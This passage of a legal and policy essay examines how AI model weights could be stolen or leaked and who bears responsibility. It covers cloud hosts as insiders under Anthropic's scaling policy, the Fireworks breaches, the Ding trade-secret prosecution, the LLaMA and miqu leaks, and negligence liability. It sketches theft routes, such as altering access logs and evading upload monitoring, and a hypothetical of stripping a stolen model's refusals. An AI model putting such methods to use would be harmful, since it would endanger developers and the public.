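Six months later Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. He started from the list of attackers that the ASL-3 standard was meant to stop, which included "corporate espionage teams" and made no exception for teams at the companies that host Claude.

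Habryka inferred that Claude's weights were in many ordinary Amazon and Google data centres, based on the regions where customers could buy the model. Anthropic had just announced a partnership that would add Microsoft data centres. He argued that if a senior executive at one of those companies ordered a theft, the company's espionage team could reach the machines, alter the access logs or redirect a new copy of the model to a different server. Anthropic probably had no cameras there and no logs it could trust. With unlimited physical access, a competent team could read the weights out of a running machine.

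For the last step, Habryka relied partly on Anthropic's paper about confidential computing. The paper listed precautions against physical attack that weren't standard practice, which he took as a sign that Anthropic's hosts hadn't adopted them all. He concluded that a developer's weights are at most as secure as its computing providers make them, and that Anthropic, which had promised to resist corporate spies, probably couldn't resist spies at those providers.

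Another exception in the policy might have covered the hosts. It excluded about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state and the ability to develop new attacks using unknown software flaws. Habryka thought the hosts didn't fit this description because they had no state behind them and wouldn't need new flaws to get into their own buildings. He also thought counting them would make it hard to keep the list to ten.

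He thought Anthropic should be held to the wording of its policy, though he didn't think the company was especially reckless and wasn't sure that better security there would be good for the world. He estimated a chance of about 50 per cent that one of the three hosts had a team capable of such a theft, but about 6 per cent that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year.

### Two replies and two meanings of "insider"

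Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections without exception to every environment where it deployed models, including clouds. He declined to discuss particular partners. Habryka asked whether this meant that no host could extract the weights even with an executive's support. According to Habryka, Clinton replied in a brief email that the May change on sophisticated insiders addressed the concern.

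Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, said the change put Habryka's scenario outside the policy. He doubted that the hosts had teams for stealing from their partners, or that their executives would approve such theft while AI was anywhere near its present abilities. Both replies can be true, because Anthropic could apply the same standard in every data centre, and that standard could fail to cover the same attackers in each one.

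Karnofsky's position depends on treating people at the host as insiders. He cited a definition from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, that counts anyone with authorised access to an organisation's resources as an insider, including vendors and repair staff. The technician who opens the cabinet could therefore be an Anthropic insider even if they have never worked for Anthropic. Karnofsky thought this was a natural category because authorised access creates similar problems whoever employs the person, and because a company has its own reasons to keep the group small and vetted.

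Habryka thought "insiders" clearly meant Anthropic's employees and, at most, its contractors. Otherwise, he argued, Anthropic could send readable weights to the head of a competing company, watch him misuse them and still say it had kept its policy. Habryka, an outsider, guessed that Karnofsky's definition of a sophisticated insider covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and the people he had asked had imagined 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that people inside Anthropic would outnumber those outside it, and that he didn't think thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights.

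The policy defined sophisticated insiders by their access to *systems that process* weights, but Karnofsky said he had taken this to mean authorised access to the weights themselves. He didn't know why the policy used the broader wording. Most data centre managers can access the machines but have no authority to read what is on them. If they aren't sophisticated insiders, the exclusion doesn't cover them, and Habryka's original argument applies again. Karnofsky guessed that these managers would find the weights quite difficult to steal, but he wasn't confident.

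The policy's wording supports Habryka's reading. Its list of attackers refers to "internal employees", and the changelog justifies the exclusion by the small number of *employees* who could steal a model. That reason doesn't apply to the staff of three of the world's largest companies, whom Anthropic neither hires nor counts. But security specialists often use "insider" in Karnofsky's wider sense. RAND's 2024 report doesn't settle the question, because it gives company employees as an example of an insider threat without saying they are the only one.

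Habryka also claimed more than his evidence supports. He showed that the policy probably promised protection against the hosts, but he inferred the state of their data centres from public documents. Amazon's promise about its Nitro machines is some evidence against him, though such a design is weakest against a team with physical access to the chips and the backing of Amazon's executives.

### What Anthropic's current policy says

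Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version, and Habryka suggested an explicit exception for large hosts, a different word or a definition. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. Version 3.4, in force from 8 July, makes none of these changes. It doesn't define "insider" or mention cloud hosts. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report still includes the old definition of sophisticated insiders.

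The new version mostly avoids the dispute because it commits Anthropic to less. Anthropic now agrees to maintain or improve on its ASL-3 protections and to publish updates, but the policy no longer lists the attackers those protections must defeat. Version 3.4 also drops version 2.2's requirement that Anthropic document how its models would meet the standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards.

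Anthropic's tougher language is in a set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. For the most capable models, it recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4 and protection against malicious "employees and other insiders" with the highest access. The phrase suggests that some insiders aren't employees, which is closer to Karnofsky's reading. Anthropic also says that companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime needn't treat each other as threats to their weights. A host that develops its own models could qualify for this exemption, but no such regime exists yet.

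Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, also reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with it. The company must report noteworthy departures from the protections it has described. But it may redact its public reports to honour contracts with third parties, so a host could use its contract to keep the public from learning how it guards the weights. An outside reviewer would see nearly everything, but the policy requires such a review only when a heavily redacted report covers models above a high capability threshold, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, asks for one.

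### Other companies' policies

Other developers had said no more about hosts in their 2025 frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for threat models covering weight theft and for outside security audits, but did not specify whether a host's staff count as insiders. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended protection levels based on RAND's scale. Google has less need to address the question for its own models because it runs most of them in its own data centres.

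Amazon and Microsoft also published frameworks that year, but these mainly cover models the two companies develop themselves. A company can therefore promise strong protection for the weights it trained, while its duties towards a cloud customer's weights depend on a confidential contract. xAI, which develops the Grok models, said its security was sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing its critical model information, but its framework made no promise about anyone else's models.

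### Renting from a rival

xAI soon became a test of these policies, because it merged into SpaceX in February 2026 and, as Alderson recounts, announced a deal to rent capacity to Anthropic at the start of May. The agreements cover two data centres, Colossus and Colossus II. A company that develops Grok therefore owns machines on which its competitor runs models.

A Claude model can run there only if its weights are readable in the chips. On Karnofsky's broad reading, SpaceX staff with persistent access to those machines are sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic's protections don't have to stop them. On Habryka's reading, a SpaceX team acting on an executive's orders would be a corporate espionage team, which Anthropic's protections are supposed to stop. The broad reading would leave Anthropic in the odd position of claiming to keep out spies from every rival except the one with the best access.

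Karnofsky's doubts about motive seem stronger here than his definition. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that SpaceX makes more than half its money by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google. SpaceX would risk that income if it stole either company's weights, and no evidence suggests that it has tried. A single employee who hoped to improve Grok, or to sell the weights elsewhere, would have less to lose than the company.

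Either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice. If SpaceX ended them because it valued its own models more than the rent, the departing tenant's weights might still be on SpaceX's machines during those three months. A developer would want a contractual right to verify that every copy had been deleted, but whether Anthropic has that right isn't public.

### The Fireworks breaches

A host may also rent its machines from another host, as customers of Fireworks AI learned in October 2026. Fireworks, a Californian company with more than 10,000 customers, runs AI models for other businesses. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes two intrusions, the first of which Fireworks discovered on 6 October. In that intrusion, a known criminal group stole account and billing information from a limited number of customers, along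 with "secrets", meaning credentials that give people or programs access to a system.

The second began on 23 October, when criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day an intruder reached the machines through that provider and ran an unauthorised program on them. The hackers accessed internal data, invoices, payment histories, datasets and other AI-related material. Fireworks hired the security company Palo Alto Networks to investigate and began revoking the compromised credentials.

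Notion, which makes software for organising documents, was one of the affected customers. It had used Fireworks to run open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and to sort data for a feature that showed customers how they used AI. Notion said Fireworks notified it of the incident on 2 November, nine days after the intruder reached the development machines. Notion disconnected its systems and deleted its data from Fireworks. Four days later, Fireworks warned that the attackers might have accessed data belonging to Notion's customers.

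Greig doesn't report any theft of secret weights, and the hackers would have gained nothing by stealing the open-weight models Notion used. But a developer's weights could be held in a similar chain of companies. Notion's customers had entrusted their data to Notion, which passed some of it to Fireworks, which used a cloud provider's machines. Each company could choose and question only the next one in the chain. Notion could cut off Fireworks, but it couldn't inspect the cloud provider's defences or order the provider to do anything.

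Thieves don't always need the weights, because stolen credentials can give them access to a model. Google's security researchers, whose findings Greig also reports, have tracked criminals who hijack companies' model access and resell it. The researchers saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and some organisations ran up as much as $1 million before they shut the intruders out. Under the usual division of responsibility, customers must guard their own credentials, so they may have to pay these charges even if the thief never touches the weights.

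Liability caps protect the owner less as the chain of contracts gets longer. Suppose a company like Fireworks rents its development machines for $100,000 a month on standard terms. It could recover at most $1.2 million from its cloud provider, however many of its own customers lost data through those machines. Each customer's claim against the company would be subject to a second cap in their contract. A customer would have no contract with the cloud provider, so to sue it directly, the customer would have to rely on a duty of care or argue sub-bailment, which courts have so far applied to goods such as furs and cargo.

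## Employees, contractors and licensed recipients who take or leak weights

Every company in the chain of custody relies on people who could copy the weights, and their duties to the developer depend largely on who employs them. The developer's own engineer owes it loyalty, but a technician at its cloud host owes loyalty to the host and may never have promised the developer anything. Trade secret law and criminal law bind both of them because those laws apply even without a contract.

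### What employees and contractors owe

An employee owes some duties even if the employment contract doesn't mention them. While the job lasts, an employee can't secretly work for a competitor or use the employer's confidential information for private ends. After the job ends, the unwritten duty protects only trade secrets and information of similar importance, as England's Court of Appeal held in *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986). The court let a sales manager who had left and set up a rival business use what he knew about his former employer's customers and prices. American courts likewise let people take their general skill and knowledge to the next job.

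This freedom matters a great deal for engineers who know how to train models. It hardly matters for weights, because nobody can memorise a trillion numbers and an engineer who leaves with the weights must have taken a copy.

Written contracts are stricter. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) against a Google engineer quotes the company's employment agreement, which requires staff to hold confidential information "in strict confidence", use it only for Google's benefit and keep no copies when they leave. The agreement also bars outside work that directly relates to Google's business. California generally doesn't let employers stop departing employees from joining a competitor, so developers there rely more on the promise of confidentiality.

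A contractor's duties come mainly from the contract. Contractors usually owe the developer loyalty only if they act as its agent, with authority to deal with others on its behalf, so a freelancer can often work for two rival developers at once. An employee of a data-labelling firm may have signed an agreement only with that firm, which can leave the developer unable to sue the employee for breach of contract.

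| Person | Owes loyalty to | Usually promises confidentiality to | Permission to read the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's engineer | The developer | The developer | Sometimes |
| Freelance contractor | Often nobody | The developer | Rarely |
| Contracting firm's employee | That firm | That firm, and sometimes the developer | Rarely |
| Host's technician | The host | The host | No, despite having the machine within reach |
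| Researcher or customer's employee with a licensed copy | Their own employer | The developer or their own employer | Yes |

### Computer crime after *Van Buren*

The right to read the weights matters under American law because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or who "exceed" the access they have. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for police work.

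In *Van Buren v United States* (2021), the Supreme Court voted six to three to overturn Nathan Van Buren's conviction under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that people exceed authorized access when they obtain information from files, folders or databases that are off limits to them, so a bad motive doesn't make permitted access a crime under the Act.

An engineer who is authorized to access the weights for everyday work therefore probably doesn't break the Act by copying them for a rival, though a colleague who uses the engineer's password to get them probably does. The court left open whether a written policy can put a file off limits or only a technical barrier can. A developer that lets 1,000 people read its weights may have no claim under the Act against any of them, so the drastic cuts in access that some of RAND's experts wanted would also have a legal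 benefit.

State law can fill the gap. California's computer crime statute covers people who knowingly access a computer and copy data without permission, and a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Christensen* (2015) that it can apply even if the access itself was authorised. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, like the US federal statute, depends on whether the access was authorised. The House of Lords held in 1999 that an American Express employee who was allowed to view some customers' accounts had no authority to view others. Neither that ruling nor *Van Buren* helps much against an engineer who was allowed to open the file that leaked, so prosecutors turn to trade secret law.

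### Whether copied code is a stolen good

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 made trade secret theft a federal crime in the United States, but its original version had a gap that could have mattered for weights. Sergey Aleynikov wrote software for Goldman Sachs's high-frequency trading system. On his last day at the firm, in June 2009, he uploaded more than 500,000 lines of source code to a server in Germany. He later downloaded them at home and took some to a meeting with his new employer.

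A federal jury convicted Aleynikov of transporting stolen goods and stealing a trade secret, and the judge sentenced him to just over eight years. In 2012 the federal appeals court in New York reversed both convictions. The National Stolen Property Act covers "goods, wares, merchandise", and the court found that Aleynikov had taken nothing physical from Goldman and that storing the code on his own drive afterwards didn't turn it into stolen goods.

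The trade secret charge failed because the 1996 Act covered only secrets related to a product "produced for" or "placed in" interstate or foreign commerce. Goldman never meant to sell its trading system, which was valuable because nobody else had it. The Act therefore gave less protection to software that a company kept for its own use.

Congress changed the wording that December, so the Act now covers products and services *used* in commerce or intended for such use. Under the old wording, someone who stole a model that a developer ran only for its own research could have relied on Aleynikov's defence. That defence would be much harder to make today, because the developer uses the model to build products that it sells. Congress did not amend the National Stolen Property Act. On the appeals court's reasoning, a thief who copies weights onto their own drive has not taken a good, although one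 who steals a drive from the data centre has.

New York prosecutors then charged Aleynikov under a 1967 state law against making a "tangible reproduction" of secret scientific material. A jury convicted him on one count in 2015. The trial judge set the verdict aside, partly because he thought code on a drive wasn't tangible, but an appeals court restored it. In 2018 New York's highest court agreed with the appeals court, reasoning that the code sat on a physical medium and took up space there.

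The federal and state rulings can be reconciled because the federal court considered what Aleynikov had taken from Goldman, while the state court considered the copy he had made. Whether copying weights is a crime can likewise depend on whether the statute prohibits taking something or making a copy of it.

### What Linwei Ding took from Google

The most prominent AI case under the amended Act is the prosecution of Linwei Ding, whom Google hired in 2019 to write software for its AI data centres. Ding took documents about the machines that train and run models, and the charges don't mention weights. The files described Google's own AI chips, its systems of Nvidia chips, a custom network card and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. A rival could use them to build better machines, but would still have to train its own model.

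Ding's job gave him access to this material. According to The Wire China, he had been talking to a recruiter in China since 2020, and in May 2022 he took a call with Yuan Ye, chairman of the Beijing start-up Rongshu. On 21 May he began uploading Google's material to a personal account. He copied text and screenshots into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. By the following spring he had transferred 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News Service's *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The government identified trade secrets in 2,425 of those pages.

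Google monitored and logged certain transfers out of its network, but pasting material into a notes application helped Ding avoid immediate detection. That method wouldn't work for weights, because several terabytes is too much data to paste. Ding's success shows that logging can fail to catch a patient insider, but it's weak evidence that he could have taken a model the same way.

Rongshu offered Ding the job of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. In August 2022 Yuan asked him to tell Rongshu's engineers about Google's internal library and whether any of it was confidential. Ding replied that the documents were confidential, but that a person's knowledge no longer was once they had left the job. This was a fair summary of the law, but Ding still worked for Google and had already uploaded hundreds of documents.

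In 2023 Ding founded a company, Zhisuan, and joined MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that funds start-ups. Prosecutors said he invented an email address for a Google vice president so he could supply his own reference. In November he told investors in Beijing that Zhisuan would copy and upgrade Google's computing platform. Meanwhile, a colleague in California was scanning his badge at the office door to make it look as though he was at work.

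Google noticed a new upload of 66 files in early December. Its investigator, Bradley Fuller, called Ding by video at 1 a.m. China time. Ding said he wasn't looking for another job and signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and Fuller closed the case. Three weeks later Google received a tip about the Beijing presentation, searched its logs and found the earlier uploads. The FBI raided Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

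At the trial in January 2026, Ding's lawyers argued that the files were personal notes. Prosecutors had no evidence that he had sent the secrets to anyone, or even opened the notes after uploading them. Bloomberg Law's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reported that his lawyers also accused Google and the prosecutors of turning a company's rules for its staff into criminal law. The jury convicted him on all 14 counts on 29 January. The charges covered seven categories of secret, with one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

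Judge Vince Chhabria denied Ding an acquittal or a new trial on 29 June but put off deciding whether Ding had intended to benefit China's government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August, Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions and kept the seven for theft. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) lists maximum sentences of 15 years for each espionage count and 10 years for each theft count.

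On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) also reports two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, though *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) puts the fine at $25,000. The Department of Justice announced a much longer sentence, 46 months, for Chenguang Gong, an engineer who pleaded guilty to one count after transferring more than 3,600 files from a company whose technology detected missile launches.

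The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, MLex reported in October in *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### Proving intent to benefit a state

Economic espionage is trade secret theft by someone who intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent acting for one. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, lists this intent or knowledge as the first thing prosecutors must prove.

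Prosecutors didn't have to prove that Ding was working for China, although The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* attributes the reversal to their failure to do so. Chhabria had already rejected Ding's argument that a foreign government must sponsor the theft, and had held that the thief needn't disclose the secret to anyone, as Courthouse News Service reported. In *United States v. Zheng*, another US Court of Appeals had also held that the thief's intent is enough, even without a foreign government's involvement.

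Prosecutors told the jury that Ding stole the secrets between May 2022 and April 2023, but their best evidence about the Chinese state came from autumn 2023, when he was courting state-owned companies and applying to a government talent programme. At a hearing in June, Chhabria said he found it very hard to infer Ding's intent in April from what he did in September or October.

The prosecutors answered that Ding had planned from the start to work with Chinese state bodies, and that he was still committing the same crime in December 2023, when he downloaded the files to his own computer. Chhabria thought the theft was complete by April. He also told the prosecutors that they hadn't presented the December download to the jury as a theft. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, said they could have fixed this at trial with a few sentences.

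In his August order, Chhabria was more critical of the government's evidence. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he wrote that nothing indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, and that by late 2023 Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". The distinction between intending to sell to a government and intending to benefit it is a fine one, because a government that buys a supercomputer presumably benefits from it. The appeal may test that distinction. The judge also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Adams and Brown (2026) suggest in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that Ding's clumsiness may have helped him, since it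 made a long-standing plan to help the state less believable.

Suppose an engineer copies a model's weights out of anger at the company, then sells them to a foreign ministry six months later. On Chhabria's reasoning, the copying is theft but not espionage. The sale could still be espionage, because the statute separately covers sending a stolen secret to someone else. The reversal therefore matters most when the authorities catch an insider before any delivery, which is when they most want to catch one. It matters less once a state has the weights, provided prosecutors charge the delivery and explain it to the jury.

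Prosecutors do better when there is a paper trail. Walter Liew, a California engineer, was sentenced to 15 years in prison in 2014 for stealing DuPont's method of making a white pigment. He had allegedly signed contracts worth about $28 million with companies owned by the Chinese state. Even so, prosecutors did not convict the buyers. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* reports that the Justice Department dropped its case against the state-owned Pangang Group in July 2026, a week into the trial and without explanation.

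The government can also act without a jury. On 19 October, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three linked entities under the 2022 law named in OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026). The department said Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from significant theft of American trade secrets. Sanctions can hurt a company that receives stolen weights, but they don't recover the weights.

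### xAI, Li and the new employer

A developer may care more about stopping a rival from using the file than about punishing a former engineer. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had worked on Grok, alleging that he sold about $7 million of company shares, copied confidential files to a personal device and resigned to join OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

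xAI then sued OpenAI too, accusing it of poaching staff to get at xAI's secrets. Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026. Her order, which Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes, stated that xAI pointed to eight employees who had left at around the same time but not to any misconduct by OpenAI. Even if the thefts were serious, xAI had sued the wrong party, as Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026) summarised her conclusion.

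xAI tried again with more detail about Li. On 15 June Lin dismissed the revised suit, this time without permission to amend it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she held that asking a new hire to talk about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that xAI had failed to show OpenAI induced Li to steal anything. Neither ruling cleared Li or decided xAI's separate case against him.

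The case against a new employer would probably be stronger if an employee brought it weights rather than know-how. A company can pick up a rival's methods in conversation without realising that they are secret, but running a rival's model takes a deliberate act. If the file is on its servers, the company has acquired the secret, and the dispute is then about what its managers knew.

### When the leaker's own employer has to pay

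Under the doctrine of vicarious liability, an employer is normally liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, but not for those of independent contractors. The leading English case on vicarious liability for data leaks concerned Andrew Skelton, an auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons who had a grudge against the company. His job was to send payroll data to outside auditors, but he kept a copy and published the details of nearly 100,000 colleagues online.

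In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that Morrisons wasn't vicariously liable, because Skelton was pursuing a vendetta rather than his employer's business. On the same day it held that Barclays wasn't vicariously liable for assaults allegedly committed by a doctor who had examined its job applicants as an independent contractor. American courts also tend to treat theft for private gain as outside an employee's job. If a host's employee steals a developer's weights, the developer may therefore struggle to hold the host vicariously liable, unless the stricter rule for bailees in *Morris v Martin* applies.

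The employer may still be liable for its own carelessness, for example if it ignored warnings about the employee. A contract claim is usually simpler, because a company that has promised to keep weights confidential breaks that promise when its employee leaks them, whatever the employee's motive. A well-drafted contract also makes the company responsible for its contractors, though the usual liability caps may apply.

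### Copies that lawful recipients leaked

The best-known leaks of weights came from people who had received a copy from the owner or one of its customers. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. It offered the weights to researchers who applied for them and accepted a licence that prohibited commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the files on the message board 4chan. People who download a file through BitTorrent also pass it on to others, so Meta had no central copy to remove.

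Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process, but it kept giving researchers access. It sent copyright takedown notices to websites that hosted the weights or helped people download them, though copyright may not protect weights. Meta isn't known to have sued whoever leaked the files. In July it released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download and use commercially, so the leak soon mattered less to its business.

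In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a file called "miqu" on Hugging Face, and people who tested it noticed that its answers closely resembled those of the French developer Mistral's models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. The file was a compressed, watermarked copy of an older model that Mistral had built by retraining Llama 2.

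Mensch left a comment on the file's Hugging Face page suggesting that the user consider crediting Mistral, but he didn't publicly demand that Hugging Face remove the file. Mistral could joke about the leak because it had newer models and already gave some of its weights away. A watermark can help an owner identify which customer's copy leaked. That would have been useful to Meta, which had sent the same weights to many researchers. Once it had identified the customer, Mistral could have sued for breach of contract if its terms required confidentiality, without having to show that the customer's employee was acting in the course of the job.

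These leaks seem to contradict the International AI Safety Report, an expert review backed by about 30 governments, which stated that nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025. The two are consistent if "theft" means taking weights from systems where the thief had no right to copy them, since the people who leaked LLaMA and miqu probably didn't have to break into anything. As with a theft, though, strangers had a working copy that the owner couldn't recall.

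The known incidents of 2026, such as the contractors' use of Mythos Preview and the Fireworks breaches, don't contradict that statement. But the lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. Google owned the laptop, network and cloud service that Ding used, but still took 19 months to discover his first uploads.

### What whistleblowers may disclose

Someone may also take weights to expose a danger. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives whistleblowers narrow immunity from liability under federal and state trade secret law. It protects those who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, or who include it in a court filing made under seal. The immunity covers contractors and consultants as well as employees. If an employer's confidentiality agreement with a worker doesn't mention the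 immunity, the employer can't recover extra damages or legal fees from that worker under the Act.

The Act wouldn't protect an engineer who posted weights online to prove that a model was dangerous, or who sent them to a journalist or an independent safety researcher. To be protected, the engineer must also suspect that someone broke the law, and a model can be dangerous even if no one has. Even a confidential disclosure to an official gives no immunity from computer misuse or export control law, and the Act expressly doesn't excuse breaking into a system to get the material.

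Courts have also been reluctant to accept the immunity before hearing evidence. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had carried boxes of documents out of its office and given them to his lawyer. He argued that he was reporting wrongdoing, but a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case because there was no evidence yet of what the documents contained or whether he had used them only to report wrongdoing.

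An engineer who gave the weights to an official would have particular trouble explaining why the official needed them. Test results, internal messages or a demonstration through ordinary model access would usually prove the engineer's claim, and the official's computer may be much less secure than the developer's servers. The official could instead seek a court order requiring the developer to preserve the model and let experts examine it.

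The EU's trade secrets directive allows disclosure to a wider range of people than officials and lawyers. It protects people who reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. An engineer who published weights would still have to convince a court that this was their purpose, even though publication would make the dangerous model available to anyone.

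## Liability to strangers harmed by stolen weights

Suppose a criminal gang steals a copy of a frontier model's weights, trains away the model's refusals and uses it to break into a hospital's computers. The hospital turns ambulances away, a patient dies on the longer journey, and the hospital's caterer loses a month of orders. The patient's family and the caterer can sue the gang, but the gang may be abroad, penniless or impossible to identify, so they would rather sue the developer, the host or the employee whose carelessness allowed the theft.

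Strangers harmed by stolen weights have no contract with whoever owned or held them, and bailment protects only the owner of the goods, so their main hope is a negligence claim. They would have to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it by being careless, and so caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. No court appears to have decided such a claim over model weights, so the best guides are cases about other dangerous things that were stolen.

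### When a thief's crime excuses the owner

Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026) that American negligence law already covers careless storage of model weights. Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes reasonable care to the people it might hurt. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that guards a model poorly against its own insiders, one of whom steals it and uses it to kill many people. Negligence law would help the victims, but products liability, the special regime for defective goods, would not, because it applies only to things a company sells or distributes.

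The developer's obvious defense is that the thief did the harm. Courts once readily accepted this defense when a deliberate crime came between one person's carelessness and another's injury. Section 449 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, rejects it when the likelihood of the crime is what made the conduct careless. For example, a bank guard who falls asleep can't blame the robbers, because the guard was there to protect against robbery.

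The D.C. Circuit applied this rule to a truck in *Ross v. Hartman* (1943). Hartman's agent left the truck in a public alley with the key in the ignition, so that a garage attendant could take it inside for the night. Within two hours a stranger drove it away and ran over Ross. A traffic regulation required drivers to lock unattended vehicles, and the court reasoned that its purpose was to protect people in the street, since a stolen truck is much more dangerous to them than a stolen bicycle. Breaking the regulation was therefore negligent, and it was "immaterial" that the thief's conduct was probably criminal. The court overruled its own 1916 decision on very similar facts.

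The Supreme Court of California reached the opposite result in *Richards v. Stanley* (1954). Mrs Stanley had left her car on a San Francisco street with the key in it, and a thief driving it hit Richards, a motorcyclist. The city had a similar regulation, but under its terms a breach had no bearing on civil lawsuits. The court accepted that a law against leaving keys in cars could create a duty to people on the street, but without one that applied in civil lawsuits, Stanley had no duty to protect Richards from a thief's bad driving. The court reasoned that someone who lends a car is liable only if she has reason to think the borrower is a poor driver, and Stanley had no reason to think a thief would be one.

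That reasoning depends on a car being an ordinary thing that most adults can use safely. A year later, in *Richardson v. Ham*, the same court held that a contractor did have a duty to lock its bulldozer. Young men who had been drinking had started it, found they couldn't stop it and abandoned it while it was still moving.

English courts have taken a position close to *Richards*. In *Topp v London Country Bus* (1993), a bus company left a minibus unlocked with the key in it, and a thief took it and killed a cyclist. The Court of Appeal held that the company owed her no duty. But in an earlier case about vandals who burned down an empty cinema, Lord Goff accepted that an owner might be liable for creating a source of danger that others could foreseeably set off. He gave the example of someone who stores fireworks for a village's Guy Fawkes night display in an unlocked shed when mischievous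 boys live nearby.

Whether weights are more like the car or the fireworks depends partly on who is likely to steal them. A rival might want only a cheap model to sell, much as most car thieves want a car to drive. The fireworks are a better comparison for "helpful-only" variants, which do not refuse harmful requests, and for any model that its developer withholds from the public because the developer has recognized that it could help people make weapons.

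An American case about anthrax is closer still. Robert Stevens, a photo editor in Florida, died in October 2001 after someone mailed anthrax spores to his workplace. His widow sued the US government, alleging that the spores came from an army laboratory that had guarded them badly. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), Florida's Supreme Court held that a laboratory handling such material owes the public reasonable care to stop others from taking and spreading it. Ramakrishnan cites the case as evidence that courts often refuse to excuse a defendant who let a thief take something dangerous, at least when the harm is highly foreseeable and especially severe. The government later settled, so the lawsuit never established whether the laboratory had been careless. A frontier model also has many more innocent uses than anthrax, which gives a developer more room to argue that it couldn't foresee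 a killing.

Time and distance can also defeat a claim. In *Casey v. Corson and Gruman Company*, a thief took a truck from a business lot in Washington and crashed it many hours later, south of Petersburg in Virginia. The court considered the crash too remote from the failure to remove the key from the ignition. A gang might use stolen weights a year after the theft and on another continent. But a car thief is probably most dangerous while fleeing, whereas stolen weights remain as dangerous as on the first day until defenders catch up with what the model can do.

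Foreseeability will therefore be the main dispute over duty. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, which Ramakrishnan wrote with Gregory Smith and Conor Downey in 2024, covers harm done by third parties. According to its findings, as reprinted in *AI Liability* (2024), most American courts hold defendants liable for negligently enabling a foreseeable crime, but some require the crime to have been especially foreseeable, and others refuse liability on policy grounds. The report predicts that states will disagree about AI as they have about guns. It suggests that developers' own precautions and public warnings make misuse easier to foresee, while the novelty of the harm makes it harder. Theft itself would be hard to call unforeseeable, since RAND published 38 ways to steal weights in the same year.

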